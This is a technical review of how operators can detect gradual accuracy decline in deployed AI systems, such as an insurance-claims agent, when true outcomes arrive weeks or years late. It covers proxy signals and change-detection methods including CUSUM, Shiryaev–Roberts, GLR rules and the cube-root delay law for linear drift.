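# Detecting gradual behavioural shifts in AI systems when true outcomes arrive late

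## The problem of monitoring before outcomes are known

Operators usually judge a deployed AI system by comparing its outputs with the true outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient went back to hospital. The true outcome is called the label, and the time between an output and its label is the label delay. In much of finance and medicine this delay is weeks or years, so a system's accuracy can fall a long way before any label shows it. Researchers study how early an operator can detect such a decline from quantities available immediately, such as the system's own confidence scores, and how many false alarms the operator must accept in return. They draw on sequential statistics, the study of data as they arrive, and on a large machine-learning literature about "drift", which means change in data or behaviour after a system goes into use.

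### Why labels arrive late

Card fraud has some of the shorter delays. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long a working detection system took to block a card after its first fraud in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Only about 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day; most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Human investigators have to confirm each fraud, and there are too few of them. Some frauds raise no alert and are discovered weeks later, when the cardholder complains.

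Those figures cover only detected fraud. An undisputed payment can be labelled legitimate only after customers have had time to dispute it, so a complete set of labels takes longer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulates delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud.

In lending, part of the delay comes from how the label is defined. Under the Basel Framework, the international capital rules for banks (BIS, 2022), a borrower is in default when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely or when a material payment is more than 90 days overdue. Banks estimate default probabilities from one-year default rates, so a prediction that a borrower will not default takes a full year to confirm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay in credit scoring at 12 to 36 months, the life of the loan.

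In clinical settings, how long it takes to learn the true outcome depends on what the system predicts. The US Veterans Health Administration gives more than five million patients a score for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days, so the label for each score arrives three months later. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) traced that score's accuracy from 2016 to 2021 in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Other clinical systems predict death within six months, or whether a patient will ever seek treatment.

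Outcomes are often incomplete or misleading as well as late. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (Deng, 2026) points out that a fraud team's decisions affect which outcomes become visible. Similarly, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem from a children's hospital in Toronto. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient and the treatment works, the bad outcome never happens, and the correct warning looks like a mistake.

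The blind period is the stretch of recent operation for which no labels have yet arrived. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) describes inputs X_n that arrive at time n and their labels Y_n that arrive at time n + l, where the lag l may be random. With a fixed lag of 60 days, the operator has labels only for decisions at least 60 days old, so the blind period always covers the most recent 60 days.

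Bank supervision rests heavily on the labels. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "outcomes analysis", the comparison of a model's outputs with real-world results, as a component of validation. During the blind period that comparison covers only old decisions. (The guidance leaves generative and agentic AI out of its scope altogether.)

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed labels affect an ordinary detector. The simulated alarm went off when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began, and with a one-week delay, several steps later. With delays of a month or a year, it never went off. This result follows almost entirely from the simulation's length, since it lasted 20 steps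 and a month's delay took up 18 of them, but a real operator who reviews a system every quarter has the same problem.

### An example: 1,000 claims a day

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, decides 1,000 insurance claims a day. It gets 5% of them wrong, or 50 a day, and each label takes 60 days to arrive. Then its error rate starts rising by 0.1 percentage points a day.

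On day 60 of the drift, the error rate is 11%. The agent made one extra mistake on the first day, two on the second and so on up to 60, for a total of 1,830 extra mistakes before the first label from the drift period arrives. It would have made the other 3,000 mistakes in that period even without the drift.

The first labels are little help because they cover day 1, when the agent made about 51 errors instead of the normal 50, and chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about seven. If the operator sets an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, or about 71 errors in a day, the expected count reaches that threshold on day 21, but the labels for day 21 don't arrive until day 81. By then the error rate is 13.1% and the agent has made about 3,300 extra errors. Pooling evidence from several days would detect the shift somewhat sooner, but no rule that uses only labels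 can detect it in the first 60 days.

### What can change

Let X stand for an input, here the claim file, and Y for its label, here whether the insurer should have paid. The joint distribution of the two factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

P(X) describes which claims come in, and P(Y|X) describes how often a claim with given contents deserves payment. An input shift is a change in P(X). For example, the agent may receive far more claims for roof damage after a storm. Statisticians call this covariate shift if P(Y|X) stays the same. A concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). This happens when fraudsters learn to write claims that look exactly like honest ones, so that claims the agent could once safely approve are now often fraudulent. The literature uses these terms loosely. Xu and Klabjan formally define "concept drift" as any change in the joint distribution, while Solozobov keeps "real concept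 drift" for changes in P(Y|X).

A change in outcome frequencies, P(Y), is often listed as a further type of drift. It cannot happen alone, because P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs. If fraud becomes more common, either the mix of claims has changed or claims of the same kind are more often fraudulent. A change in P(Y) still deserves separate attention because it can make a system's flags less reliable. Kolla and colleagues found that the positive predictive value of the veterans' score (the share of flagged patients who were later admitted or died) fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the first and last years of the study. They attribute 18,288 additional false positives to the drift from 2016 to 2020. Nineteen input variables had shifted markedly, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the decline. Over the same period, the frequency of the outcome dropped from 3.8%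 to 3.0%. Since the score ranks patients by percentile, it flags about a tenth of them however healthy the population is, so a fall of a fifth in the outcome would by itself produce roughly the observed fall in predictive value.

The veterans' case shows the world changing around a fixed model, because the researchers recalculated every year's scores with the original coefficients. Operators of language-model systems often have no such fixed model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that drift in a deployed system may lie in the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the feedback it gets from users or the policy that governs its refusals. To cover changes beyond the prompts, the factorisation above needs another distribution, which Xie writes as Q_t: the probability of each response at time t, given the prompt and the history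 so far. If Q_t changes, the same claim file can get a different decision, so the error rate depends on the system's outputs as well as on the inputs and the outcomes that go with them.

An operator can check whether an agent itself has become worse by rerunning a few hundred old claims through today's agent. These claims already have labels, so there is no 60-day wait. The rerun cannot detect a concept shift, because the old labels reflect the old relationship between claims and outcomes. The results are also harder to interpret if the agent carries a memory of earlier cases that the rerun does not reproduce.

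Changes can also be abrupt or gradual. An abrupt change happens all at once, such as with the release of a new model version. A gradual change grows over many observations, and for a long time each day looks much like the day before. Solozobov remarks that gradual drift may stay below a detector's threshold for long periods, which is the difficulty in the claims example.

Finally, many changes do no damage. A shift is harmful if it raises the error rate beyond a tolerance the operator stated in advance. If the insurer tolerates 7%, the drift in the example becomes harmful after day 20. A storm that doubles the roof claims is harmless if the agent handles roof claims as well as any others. An alarm about it costs money, and after a few such alarms the staff start to ignore them. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the measure used. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision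 Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) observes that a credit model can go on ranking applicants in nearly the same order while their actual probabilities of default shift. A lender who uses only the ranking might lose little, but one who sets interest rates from the probabilities would misprice its loans.

### Signals that stand in for the label

A proxy signal is a quantity that the operator can measure before the label arrives and uses in its place. The table draws mainly on Solozobov's seven categories, with a separate row for the LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs.

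| Proxy signal | What it observes | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Whether recent inputs resemble those of a reference period | Reacts to harmless changes |
| Output scores | Whether the system's scores or decisions are spread differently from before | Misses changes that leave the scores alone |
| Confidence | How sure the system is of its answers | Can stay high after a concept shift |
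| Disagreement between models | How often a second model answers the same input differently | Silent when both models make the same mistake |
| LLM judge | The grade another model gives each output | The judge may share the system's errors |
| Operational signals | How often staff override decisions or customers complain | Days or weeks late; also moves with staffing and policy |
| Early labels | The error rate among cases whose outcomes arrive first | Early cases may not be typical |
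| Substitute labels | What fixed rules, anomaly scores or outside data imply about the outcome | Fraudsters can learn to satisfy them |

Some concept shifts don't change the inputs, scores or confidence, so signals computed only from these can't detect them.

Hospitals already use the quick signals when labels arrive late. Yan and colleagues report that every night, software at the Toronto hospital compares the past month's inputs and predictions with those from the model's development. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* proposes a more modest role for such comparisons, in which an alarm triggers the expensive work of obtaining true labels, and those labels determine whether the model has got worse. Banks commonly watch the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has moved from its reference, and treat a value above 0.2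 as significant. Solozobov objects that nobody has established the error rates of that threshold.

### How to measure a detector

A detector is a rule for deciding, as each new value of a signal arrives, whether to sound an alarm. A false alarm is one that sounds before anything has changed. The average run length is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing ever changes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) writes it as E_∞(T), where T is the time of the alarm and ∞ means that the change never comes. A rule with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, independently of other days, has an average run length of 100 days, but it has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm during a 60-day blind period.

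Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens this delay but causes more false alarms. In the theory of optimal detection, the aim is therefore to minimise the delay for a given average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed.

Most of that theory uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the change has happened divided by its probability if it has not. If the claims agent's error rate jumped abruptly from 5% to 11% and labels were instant, a wrong decision would be 2.2 times as probable after the jump as before it (11 divided by 5), and a correct decision 0.937 times as probable (89 divided by 95). Taking natural logarithms of these ratios allows the evidence from successive claims to be added, with each error contributing +0.788 and each correct decision −0.065.

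While the error rate is still 5%, these contributions average about −0.023 per claim, so the running total drifts down. Once the rate is 11%, they average about +0.029 and the total climbs. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes this change of sign as the fundamental property on which detection algorithms build. The figure of 0.029 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is the average evidence per observation for the new distribution over the old, in log-likelihood units, when the new one is true. At that rate, the total climbs by 6.9, equivalent to odds of a thousand to one, in about 240 claims, or a quarter of a day's work.

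When a change is large and abrupt, nearly all the delay in detecting it comes from waiting for labels. With a slow drift, the early evidence is also weak. On the first day of the drift, the error rate has risen only from 5% to 5.1%. The KL divergence between those rates is about 0.00001, so each claim provides about 2,700 times less evidence than it would after the jump to 11%. A proxy signal could remove the wait for labels, but the early evidence would still be weak, and usually noisier because the proxy tracks errors imperfectly.

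### What kinds of evidence exist

Theorems give the firmest answers, but those answers also depend the most on assumptions. A proof can show that no detector can have an average delay below a certain bound, or that a rule's false alarms stay below a chosen rate, but it cannot show that a particular stream of claims satisfies its assumptions.

In controlled experiments, researchers know when the change began, which they don't know in practice. They can therefore count missed changes and false alarms exactly. Solozobov, for instance, added growing amounts of noise to three features of about 590,000 real card transactions. But such changes are artificial, and a detector that catches them may do worse against a fraudster.

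Outside investigators query a hosted model repeatedly over weeks or months and compare the answers. Their measurements cover systems in actual use and can show that behaviour on fixed questions has changed. The measurements seldom show why, and the investigators usually have no independent record of when the change began. Retrospective studies such as Kolla and colleagues' use the true outcomes, so they can measure the harm directly, but only years after it could have been prevented.

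Incident reports, in which a provider describes a fault in its own system, can add the fault's cause and date, and sometimes why existing checks missed it. They cover only faults that someone noticed and chose to publish, so they cannot show how common such faults are. In three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI after deployment, the US standards agency NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

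## Theory: the fastest possible detection of abrupt and gradual change

Even an operator who learned every outcome immediately would have to wait before concluding that a system had got worse, because a few extra errors can occur by chance. The theory of quickest change detection gives the shortest possible wait. In its classical form, observations are independent and follow a known distribution, f₀, until an unknown moment, and another known distribution, f₁, afterwards. Suppose for now that labels for the claims agent arrive instantly, so each observation is whether a decision was right or wrong.

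### The CUSUM rule

The best-known rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Older control charts compared only the latest measurement with a limit, as the three-standard-deviation alarm on daily error counts does. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that such charts can be very slow to detect small changes because they ignore past measurements. Page's rule keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative:

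W₀ = 0,  Wₙ₊₁ = max(0, Wₙ + log[f₁(Xₙ₊₁) / f₀(Xₙ₊₁)]).

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the operator wants to detect a jump in the error rate from 5% to 8%. A wrong decision adds log(0.08/0.05) = 0.470 to the total, and a right one adds log(0.92/0.95) = −0.032. The table covers eight decisions. Its last column shows a related rule, Shiryaev–Roberts, discussed below.

| Decision | Outcome | CUSUM total W | Shiryaev–Roberts total R |
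|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.97 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 1.91 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.470 | 4.65 |
| 4 | right | 0.438 | 5.47 |
| 5 | right | 0.406 | 6.27 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.876 | 11.63 |
| 7 | right | 0.844 | 12.23 |
| 8 | right | 0.812 | 12.81 |

It takes 15 correct decisions in a row to offset one error. With a threshold of 13.8, which suits an average run length of a million decisions, two errors in eight decisions are far too few to trigger an alarm.

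Without the reset, the total would keep falling while the agent behaved normally. At a 5% error rate it falls by 0.0070 per decision on average, so after 100,000 decisions it would be near −700. If the error rate then jumped to 8%, the total would need about 86,000 more decisions to climb back to zero. The reset also means the operator doesn't need to know when the change began, because W equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios from any possible starting point to the latest decision, including a sum of zero for the possibility that the change has not started yet. The operator has to store only one number.

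### What "fastest" means

No rule with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, as Tartakovsky notes in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*. A rule that is unusually sensitive on day 100 will quickly detect a change that comes that day, but it must be less sensitive on other days to keep the same average run length. Theorists therefore have to decide how to weigh the possible times against each other, and three definitions of the best rule have become standard.

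In the early 1960s, Shiryaev treated the time of the change as random. If the change has not yet begun, it begins at each observation with the same small probability ρ. The aim is to minimise the average delay while limiting the probability of an alarm before the change. Shiryaev proved that the best rule uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the change has already happened, and sounds the alarm when that probability reaches a threshold.

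Lorden, in 1971, dropped the assumption about timing. Lorden's criterion takes the average delay at the worst possible time of change, after the worst possible sequence of earlier observations:

sup over n of ess sup Eₙ[(T − n)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁],

where T is the time of the alarm, n the time of the change and "ess sup" means the worst case over histories that have a positive probability. Among rules whose average run length is at least 1/α, the best is the one that makes this quantity smallest. Pollak's later criterion keeps the worst time of change but averages over the histories in which no false alarm has yet occurred:

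sup over n of Eₙ[T − n | T ≥ n].

Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure somewhat pessimistic. They also report an interpretation by Moustakides that helps in choosing between Lorden's measure and Pollak's. In it, an adversary picks the moment of change to cause the longest delay. Lorden's measure gives the delay if the adversary can see the monitored data, and Pollak's gives the delay if the adversary knows only how the detection rule performs. Fraudsters who know an insurer's methods but cannot see its error counts resemble the second adversary.

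The two criteria give the same number for CUSUM. Its total never falls below zero, so the worst case is a change that begins when the total is zero, as it is at the start.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by the first of these worst-case criteria, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the smallest possible delay approaches 1 as the run length grows. In the mid-1980s Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any run length, provided the threshold gives precisely that run length. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) still starts from this theorem.

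The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is nearly optimal by Pollak's criterion. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, where CUSUM keeps only the largest:

R₀ = 0,  Rₙ₊₁ = (1 + Rₙ) × f₁(Xₙ₊₁) / f₀(Xₙ₊₁).

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule's detection delay stays within a constant of the best possible delay, however long the run length. Pollak showed that if the rule starts from a random value, this gap shrinks to zero as the run length grows. According to Tartakovsky (2018), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models*, a carefully chosen fixed starting value does slightly better, so Pollak's version is still not exactly optimal. The ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal in a setting that resembles long-term monitoring, where the operator restarts the rule after each false alarm and the change comes only after many restarts.

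An operator might prefer to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM with a constant threshold cannot do this because, if nothing ever changes, it will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1. The operator would have to keep raising the threshold, and Tartakovsky's analysis of this constraint shows that the detection delay would then grow with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. The monitor would therefore take longer to detect a change in a system that had worked well for ten years than in a new one.

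### The limit on detection delay

For an abrupt change, all these results lead to one approximation:

delay ≈ |log α| / D,

where α is one divided by the average run length and D is the KL divergence of f₁ from f₀. After the change, each observation contributes D units of evidence on average, and a reliable alarm needs |log α| units in total.

The lower bound comes from comparing the probability of an alarm with and without the change. Suppose a rule often sounds the alarm within n observations of a change, while the log-likelihood ratio since the change is still below some level C. Data with a log-likelihood ratio below C are at most e^C times as probable with the change as without it, so the same alarm must also occur fairly often when nothing has changed. But a rule with an average run length of 1/α has some stretch of n observations in which the probability of a false alarm is at most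 about nα. If C is well below |log α|, the false alarms would exceed this limit, so the rule cannot often sound the alarm until the log-likelihood ratio is close to |log α|.

Showing that a rule can achieve the bound is easier. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a new observation has an expected value of 1, so each observation raises the expected value of R by 1. A Shiryaev–Roberts rule that raises an alarm when R reaches a million must therefore run for at least a million observations on average before a false alarm. R is a sum of positive terms, and whenever CUSUM's total, W, is above zero, it is the logarithm of the largest term, so it cannot exceed log R. CUSUM with a threshold of log(1,000,000), about 13.8, therefore also has an average run length of at least a million.

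For the jump from 5% to 8%,

D = 0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.0321 ≈ 0.0081,

and a run length of one million decisions, or 1,000 days, gives a delay of about 13.8/0.0081 ≈ 1,710 decisions. At 1,000 claims a day, that is less than two days, in which the agent makes about 51 extra errors. If each label took 60 days to arrive, the wait would add 1,800 more.

The false-alarm requirement has little effect on the delay. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, a run length ten times longer adds only about 285 decisions. The size of the change matters much more. If the jump is half as large, from 5% to 6.5%, D falls to 0.0022 and the delay rises to about 6,360 decisions. For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so halving the jump nearly quadruples the delay.

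The formula describes the limit of very long run lengths and can be well off at practical lengths. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a finer version, (|log α| − c)/D, where c is a constant that is large in this case. With a threshold of 13.8, the true average run length is above 100 million decisions, as estimated by a standard approximation that treats the running total as a continuous random motion and corrects for the size of its jumps. The operator asked for only one million, which a threshold of about 8.7 gives, with a delay of roughly 970 decisions.

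The first-order formula can also underestimate the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation, with ρ = 0.01 and a false-alarm probability of 0.00056. The average delay was 18.6 observations, while the formula gives 14.7.

### Gradual change

In a gradual decline there is no single f₁. Liang and colleagues keep the fixed, known baseline but let every observation after the start of the change have its own distribution. They replace the constant rate D with a growth function,

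g(n) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ,

where Dᵢ is the KL divergence of the i-th observation's distribution from the baseline. So g(n) is the total evidence the operator can expect after n observations. For an abrupt change it is simply nD.

Their main theorem says that, as α approaches zero, no rule with an average run length of at least 1/α can have a worst-case delay below

g⁻¹(|log α|) × (1 + o(1)),

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g and o(1) stands for a term that vanishes in the limit. In other words, the alarm has to wait until the expected evidence reaches |log α|, just as before. The bound holds for both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria. (If the evidence grows differently depending on when the change begins, g⁻¹ takes the slowest case.) The proof also needs the actual evidence to stay close to its expected value, which for independent observations follows if its variance grows more slowly than g(n)².

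The theorem requires that log g⁻¹(x) = o(x), which means that the time needed to collect x units of evidence must grow more slowly than any exponential in x. Every change that keeps getting worse satisfies this condition, but some changes that fade away do not. Suppose a fault partly corrects itself, so that the KL divergence of the n-th observation shrinks like 1/n. The evidence then grows only like log n. If g(n) were exactly log n, g⁻¹(|log α|) would be 1/α, which is the average run length, so we would expect a false alarm by the time there was enough evidence of the real change. Slower fading, like n^(−θ) with θ below 1, still satisfies the condition.

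CUSUM can be extended to this setting. For each possible starting point k, the rule adds up the observations' log-likelihood ratios, assuming the change began at k, and takes the largest sum. The one-number recursion no longer works, because each new observation's log-likelihood ratio depends on when the drift is assumed to have begun. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with an exponentially growing mean and the observations 1, 0 and 10. After the second observation, the best-supported starting point is the second. After the third, it moves back to the first. The ordinary recursion could not make this correction because it would already have discarded the earlier data.

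To keep the computation manageable, they consider only starting points among the last m observations:

W(n) = max over n − m ≤ k ≤ n + 1 of the sum, from i = k to n, of log[f₁,ᵢ,ₖ(Xᵢ) / f₀(Xᵢ)].

Here f₁,ᵢ,ₖ is the distribution of observation i if the change began at k. This is the window-limited CUSUM. With a threshold of |log α|, its average run length is at least 1/α for any window. It attains the lower bound to first order if the window is longer than g⁻¹(|log α|). In simulations with an exponentially growing mean, windows of 12, 25 and 100 observations performed almost identically, although 12 was shorter than the theory requires. When the change faded, too short a window noticeably lengthened the delay.

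### The cube-root law for a linear drift

The growth function gives the delay for a steady drift in a few steps. Let a daily error count have a normal distribution with variance σ², and let its mean rise by δ each day. On day i of the drift the mean is δi above the baseline. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², so

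Dᵢ = (δi)² / 2σ²,

g(n) = (δ²/2σ²)(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ δ²n³ / 6σ².

Setting this equal to |log α| and solving for n gives

delay ≈ (6σ²|log α| / δ²)^(1/3).

The claims agent's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, so at 1,000 claims a day the expected daily error count rises by δ = 1 each day. The variance of the daily count is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5. For an average run length of 1,000 days, |log α| = 6.9, and the delay with immediate labels is about (6 × 47.5 × 6.9)^(1/3) ≈ 12.5 days. Only an eighth of the evidence has accumulated halfway through this delay, because g grows with the cube of n.

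If the drift is half as steep, the delay is 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.6 times as long, or about 20 days, and the alarm comes at a slightly lower error rate, 6.0% instead of 6.25%. Although a slower drift causes fewer extra errors per day, it causes more in total before it can be detected. The total up to the alarm is about δn²/2, which is 79 for the original drift and 99 for the slower one.

These figures are rough, first-order approximations. If the operator treats each claim as a separate observation, the run length of 1,000 days becomes one million claims, |log α| doubles to 13.8, and the same formula gives 15.8 days instead of 12.5, even though the agent, the drift and the tolerance for false alarms are the same. The discrepancy comes from the terms that the formula omits. The units of delay also matter. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* points out that a delay of 60 samples is two months with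 daily sampling and one second at 60 samples a second.

A simple alarm that sounds when a daily count passes three standard deviations does surprisingly well here. The expected count reaches that threshold on day 21, but chance usually pushes a daily count past it sooner, and a day-by-day calculation puts the average alarm at about day 14. Waiting for labels delays detection far more than using a simple rule does. With a 60-day label delay, an alarm that needs 12.5 days of evidence sounds after about 72 days. By then the error rate is above 12% and the agent has made about 2,600 extra errors, compared with 79 if there were no delay.

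The cube root is special to linear drift. Other shapes of change give other laws:

| Form of change | Evidence after n observations | Minimum delay, to first order |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, then constant | Dn | log(1/α) / D |
| Mean rises linearly | δ²n³ / 6σ² | (6σ² log(1/α) / δ²)^(1/3) |
| Mean rises exponentially at rate θ | Grows like e^(2θn) | Grows like log log(1/α) / 2θ |
| Shift in mean fades like n^(−θ), with θ below ½ | Grows like n^(1−2θ) | Grows like log(1/α)^(1/(1−2θ)) |

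For an exponentially growing fault, even an extremely strict limit on false alarms adds almost nothing to the detection delay. But if the fault fades over time, each further tightening of that limit adds more delay than the last.

### Changes that pass through phases

Some declines happen in steps. A new fraud technique might first spread among a few claimants and then become widespread. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies changes that pass through several temporary phases before reaching a permanent one. Its original example is a power line failure. The operator knows the distribution of the data in each phase but not how long each phase will last.

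For two phases, their dynamic CUSUM keeps two totals. Write Z₁ and Z₂ for the log-likelihood ratios of the new observation under the first and second phases. Then

new Ω₁ = max(0, Ω₁) + Z₁,

new Ω₂ = max(0, Ω₁, Ω₂) + Z₂,

and the alarm sounds when either total passes the threshold. The second total can start from the first, so evidence from the early phase still counts after the phase has ended.

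The delay follows from adding up the evidence in order. If the first phase lasts d₁ observations and provides D₁ units of evidence each, and the second provides D₂ each, the alarm comes when

d₁D₁ + (delay − d₁)D₂ ≈ |log α|.

Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 5% to 6.5% for 2,000 decisions and then to 8%. The first phase supplies about 4.3 of the 13.8 units needed for an alarm. The other 9.5 take about 1,170 decisions at the 8% rate, for a total delay of about 3,170. An ordinary CUSUM tuned only to 8% would need about 400 more decisions, because it gains almost nothing while the rate is 6.5%. If the first phase lasted longer than 6,360 decisions, the alarm would come during that phase.

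Zou and colleagues prove that this rule attains the smallest possible delay to first order without knowing the durations, under a condition on how its statistic returns to zero. That condition can fail when low values are more probable in one phase and high values in the other, because every observation may then count as evidence for one of the phases and the combined statistic never returns to zero. Their second version, the weighted dynamic CUSUM, subtracts small penalties for moving between phases and has a guaranteed run length for any set of distributions. Choosing the penalties involves a compromise, because smaller weights speed up detection in the temporary phase but slow it down afterwards.

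### When the new behaviour is unknown

An operator rarely knows in advance that the error rate will jump to exactly 8%, and a wrong guess can leave a smaller increase undetected. The CUSUM total with weights of 0.470 and −0.032 climbs on average only if the error rate is above 6.4%. If the rate rose to 6% and stayed there, the total would keep falling back to zero and the alarm would come only by chance, while the insurer paid for ten extra errors a day.

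The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) rule estimates the size of the change from the data. For each possible starting point, it finds the error rate that best fits the decisions since then and uses that rate in place of 8%. Lorden proved that for a large class of distributions this works as well, to first order, as knowing the true rate in advance. A mixture rule instead averages the likelihood ratio over many possible rates, with weights the operator chooses beforehand. It is also first-order optimal for every rate the weights cover, and a threshold of 1/α on the averaged ratio guarantees the run length without approximation. Tartakovsky's 2018 paper extends mixture rules to dependent data in Shiryaev's setting.

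Both rules require more computation, because neither has a simple recursion in general and the operator must keep past data. Limited-window versions reduce this burden. Searching over many possible changes also makes false alarms more likely at a given threshold, so GLR needs a higher threshold than CUSUM, though the increase becomes negligible relative to |log α| as the run length grows.

Liang and colleagues apply the same idea to gradual change, where the unknown quantity is the whole path of the drift. In their simulations, a window-limited GLR rule given only a range of possible growth rates performed nearly as well as one given the true rate. They also tested the rule on COVID-19 cases in Wayne County, New York City and Hamilton County in 2021, using a run length of 1,000 days, a 20-day window and a fixed baseline estimated from the 20 days before 15 June. In all three places, the statistic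 stayed near zero until the summer wave and rose steeply past the threshold around late July. The wave in their model eventually declines, which violates the growth condition, but they expected the theory to remain a fair guide as long as the alarm came while cases were still rising. The example shows that the rule works on messy data, but it cannot measure the delay because nobody knows exactly when the wave began.

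A third approach designs CUSUM for the harmful change that is hardest to detect. The insurer tolerates an error rate of 7%, so that change is a jump from 5% to 7%. A CUSUM tuned to this jump takes about 3,670 decisions to detect it. If the rate jumps to 8% instead, the same rule takes about 1,880 decisions, only 10% more than the 1,710 needed by a rule designed for 8%. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) describes an optimality result for this kind of rule when the new distribution is unknown and keeps changing. This is attractive for a drifting system because the operator needs to specify only what counts as harm. But the guarantee applies only after the rate has reached 7%, so it does not cover the earlier part of the drift.

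### What the optimality results assume

All these rules treat the baseline f₀ as known. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider this reasonable when changes are rare and the operator has time to estimate normal behaviour first. But even a small error in the estimate can make false alarms much more frequent. An error rate estimated from 2,000 labelled decisions has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the operator assumes a normal rate of 5% but the agent's true normal rate is 5.5%, a CUSUM with a threshold set for an average run length of 1,000 days will instead average roughly 90 days.

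*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) illustrates how the running total can drift the wrong way when the assumed distributions are further from the true ones. An upward drift before any change causes constant false alarms unless the threshold is very high, and a downward drift after the change makes detection extremely slow. E-detectors don't need a fully specified model, but they detect changes somewhat more slowly.

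The second common assumption is that observations are independent, but errors often come in clusters. One fraud ring may submit 30 similar claims in a week, and if the agent gets one wrong it may get them all wrong. A rule that counts these as 30 independent pieces of evidence will overreact. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, restates his 1998 result that CUSUM remains optimal to first order for dependent data if the operator replaces each likelihood ratio with one that takes past observations into account. But the operator then has to know how each observation depends on earlier ones, both before and after the change.

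Dependence also makes the average run length harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues warn that a long average does not always mean a low probability of an early false alarm. A rule could raise a false alarm within weeks in many runs and still have a long average because the other runs last for years. The average is a good summary when the time to a false alarm roughly follows a geometric distribution, as it did in their simulations. Otherwise, they suggest limiting the probability of a false alarm in every period of a fixed length, given that none has occurred before it.

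Finally, the operator has to specify what the change will look like. GLR and mixture rules let the operator specify a family of changes instead of a single one, but their guarantees cover only that family. A rule built to detect rising error counts has no guarantee of detecting a change in which the number of errors stays the same but each error becomes more serious.

### How a moving reference hides slow drift

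A fixed baseline goes out of date as products, customers and seasons change, so operators may prefer to compare recent data with a moving reference, such as the last seven days with the 30 days before them. This avoids many pointless alarms, but it can hide a slow drift.

A drift ten times slower than before raises the daily number of errors by 0.1 each day. The middle of the recent week is 18.5 days later than the middle of the reference month, so once the drift has lasted longer than both windows together, the recent daily average exceeds the reference average by 0.1 × 18.5 = 1.85 errors. The difference then stays the same, because the reference average rises as fast as the recent one. The standard deviation of the difference is about 2.9, so an alarm set at three standard deviations needs a difference of 8.7. On any given day the drift raises the probability of an alarm from about 0.1%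 to 0.9%. This probability hardly changes as the drift continues, even though the error rate reaches 8.65% after a year.

With a fixed baseline, the cube-root formula gives a detection delay of about 58 days for this drift, at which point the error rate is still below 5.6%. The growth function explains the difference. The gap from a fixed baseline is δi on day i, so the evidence grows with the cube of time. If the reference instead lags by ℓ days, the gap stops growing at δℓ, and the evidence then grows only in proportion to time. Even a rule designed for that exact gap, with no noise in the reference, would need about 190 days to detect the drift.

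A rule designed for larger changes may never detect a slow drift. The CUSUM tuned to a jump from 5% to 8% climbs only when recent errors exceed the reference by about 14 a day. With a lag of 18.5 days, the excess never reaches that level if daily errors rise by less than about 0.75 each day, so the CUSUM keeps returning to zero while the agent gets steadily worse.

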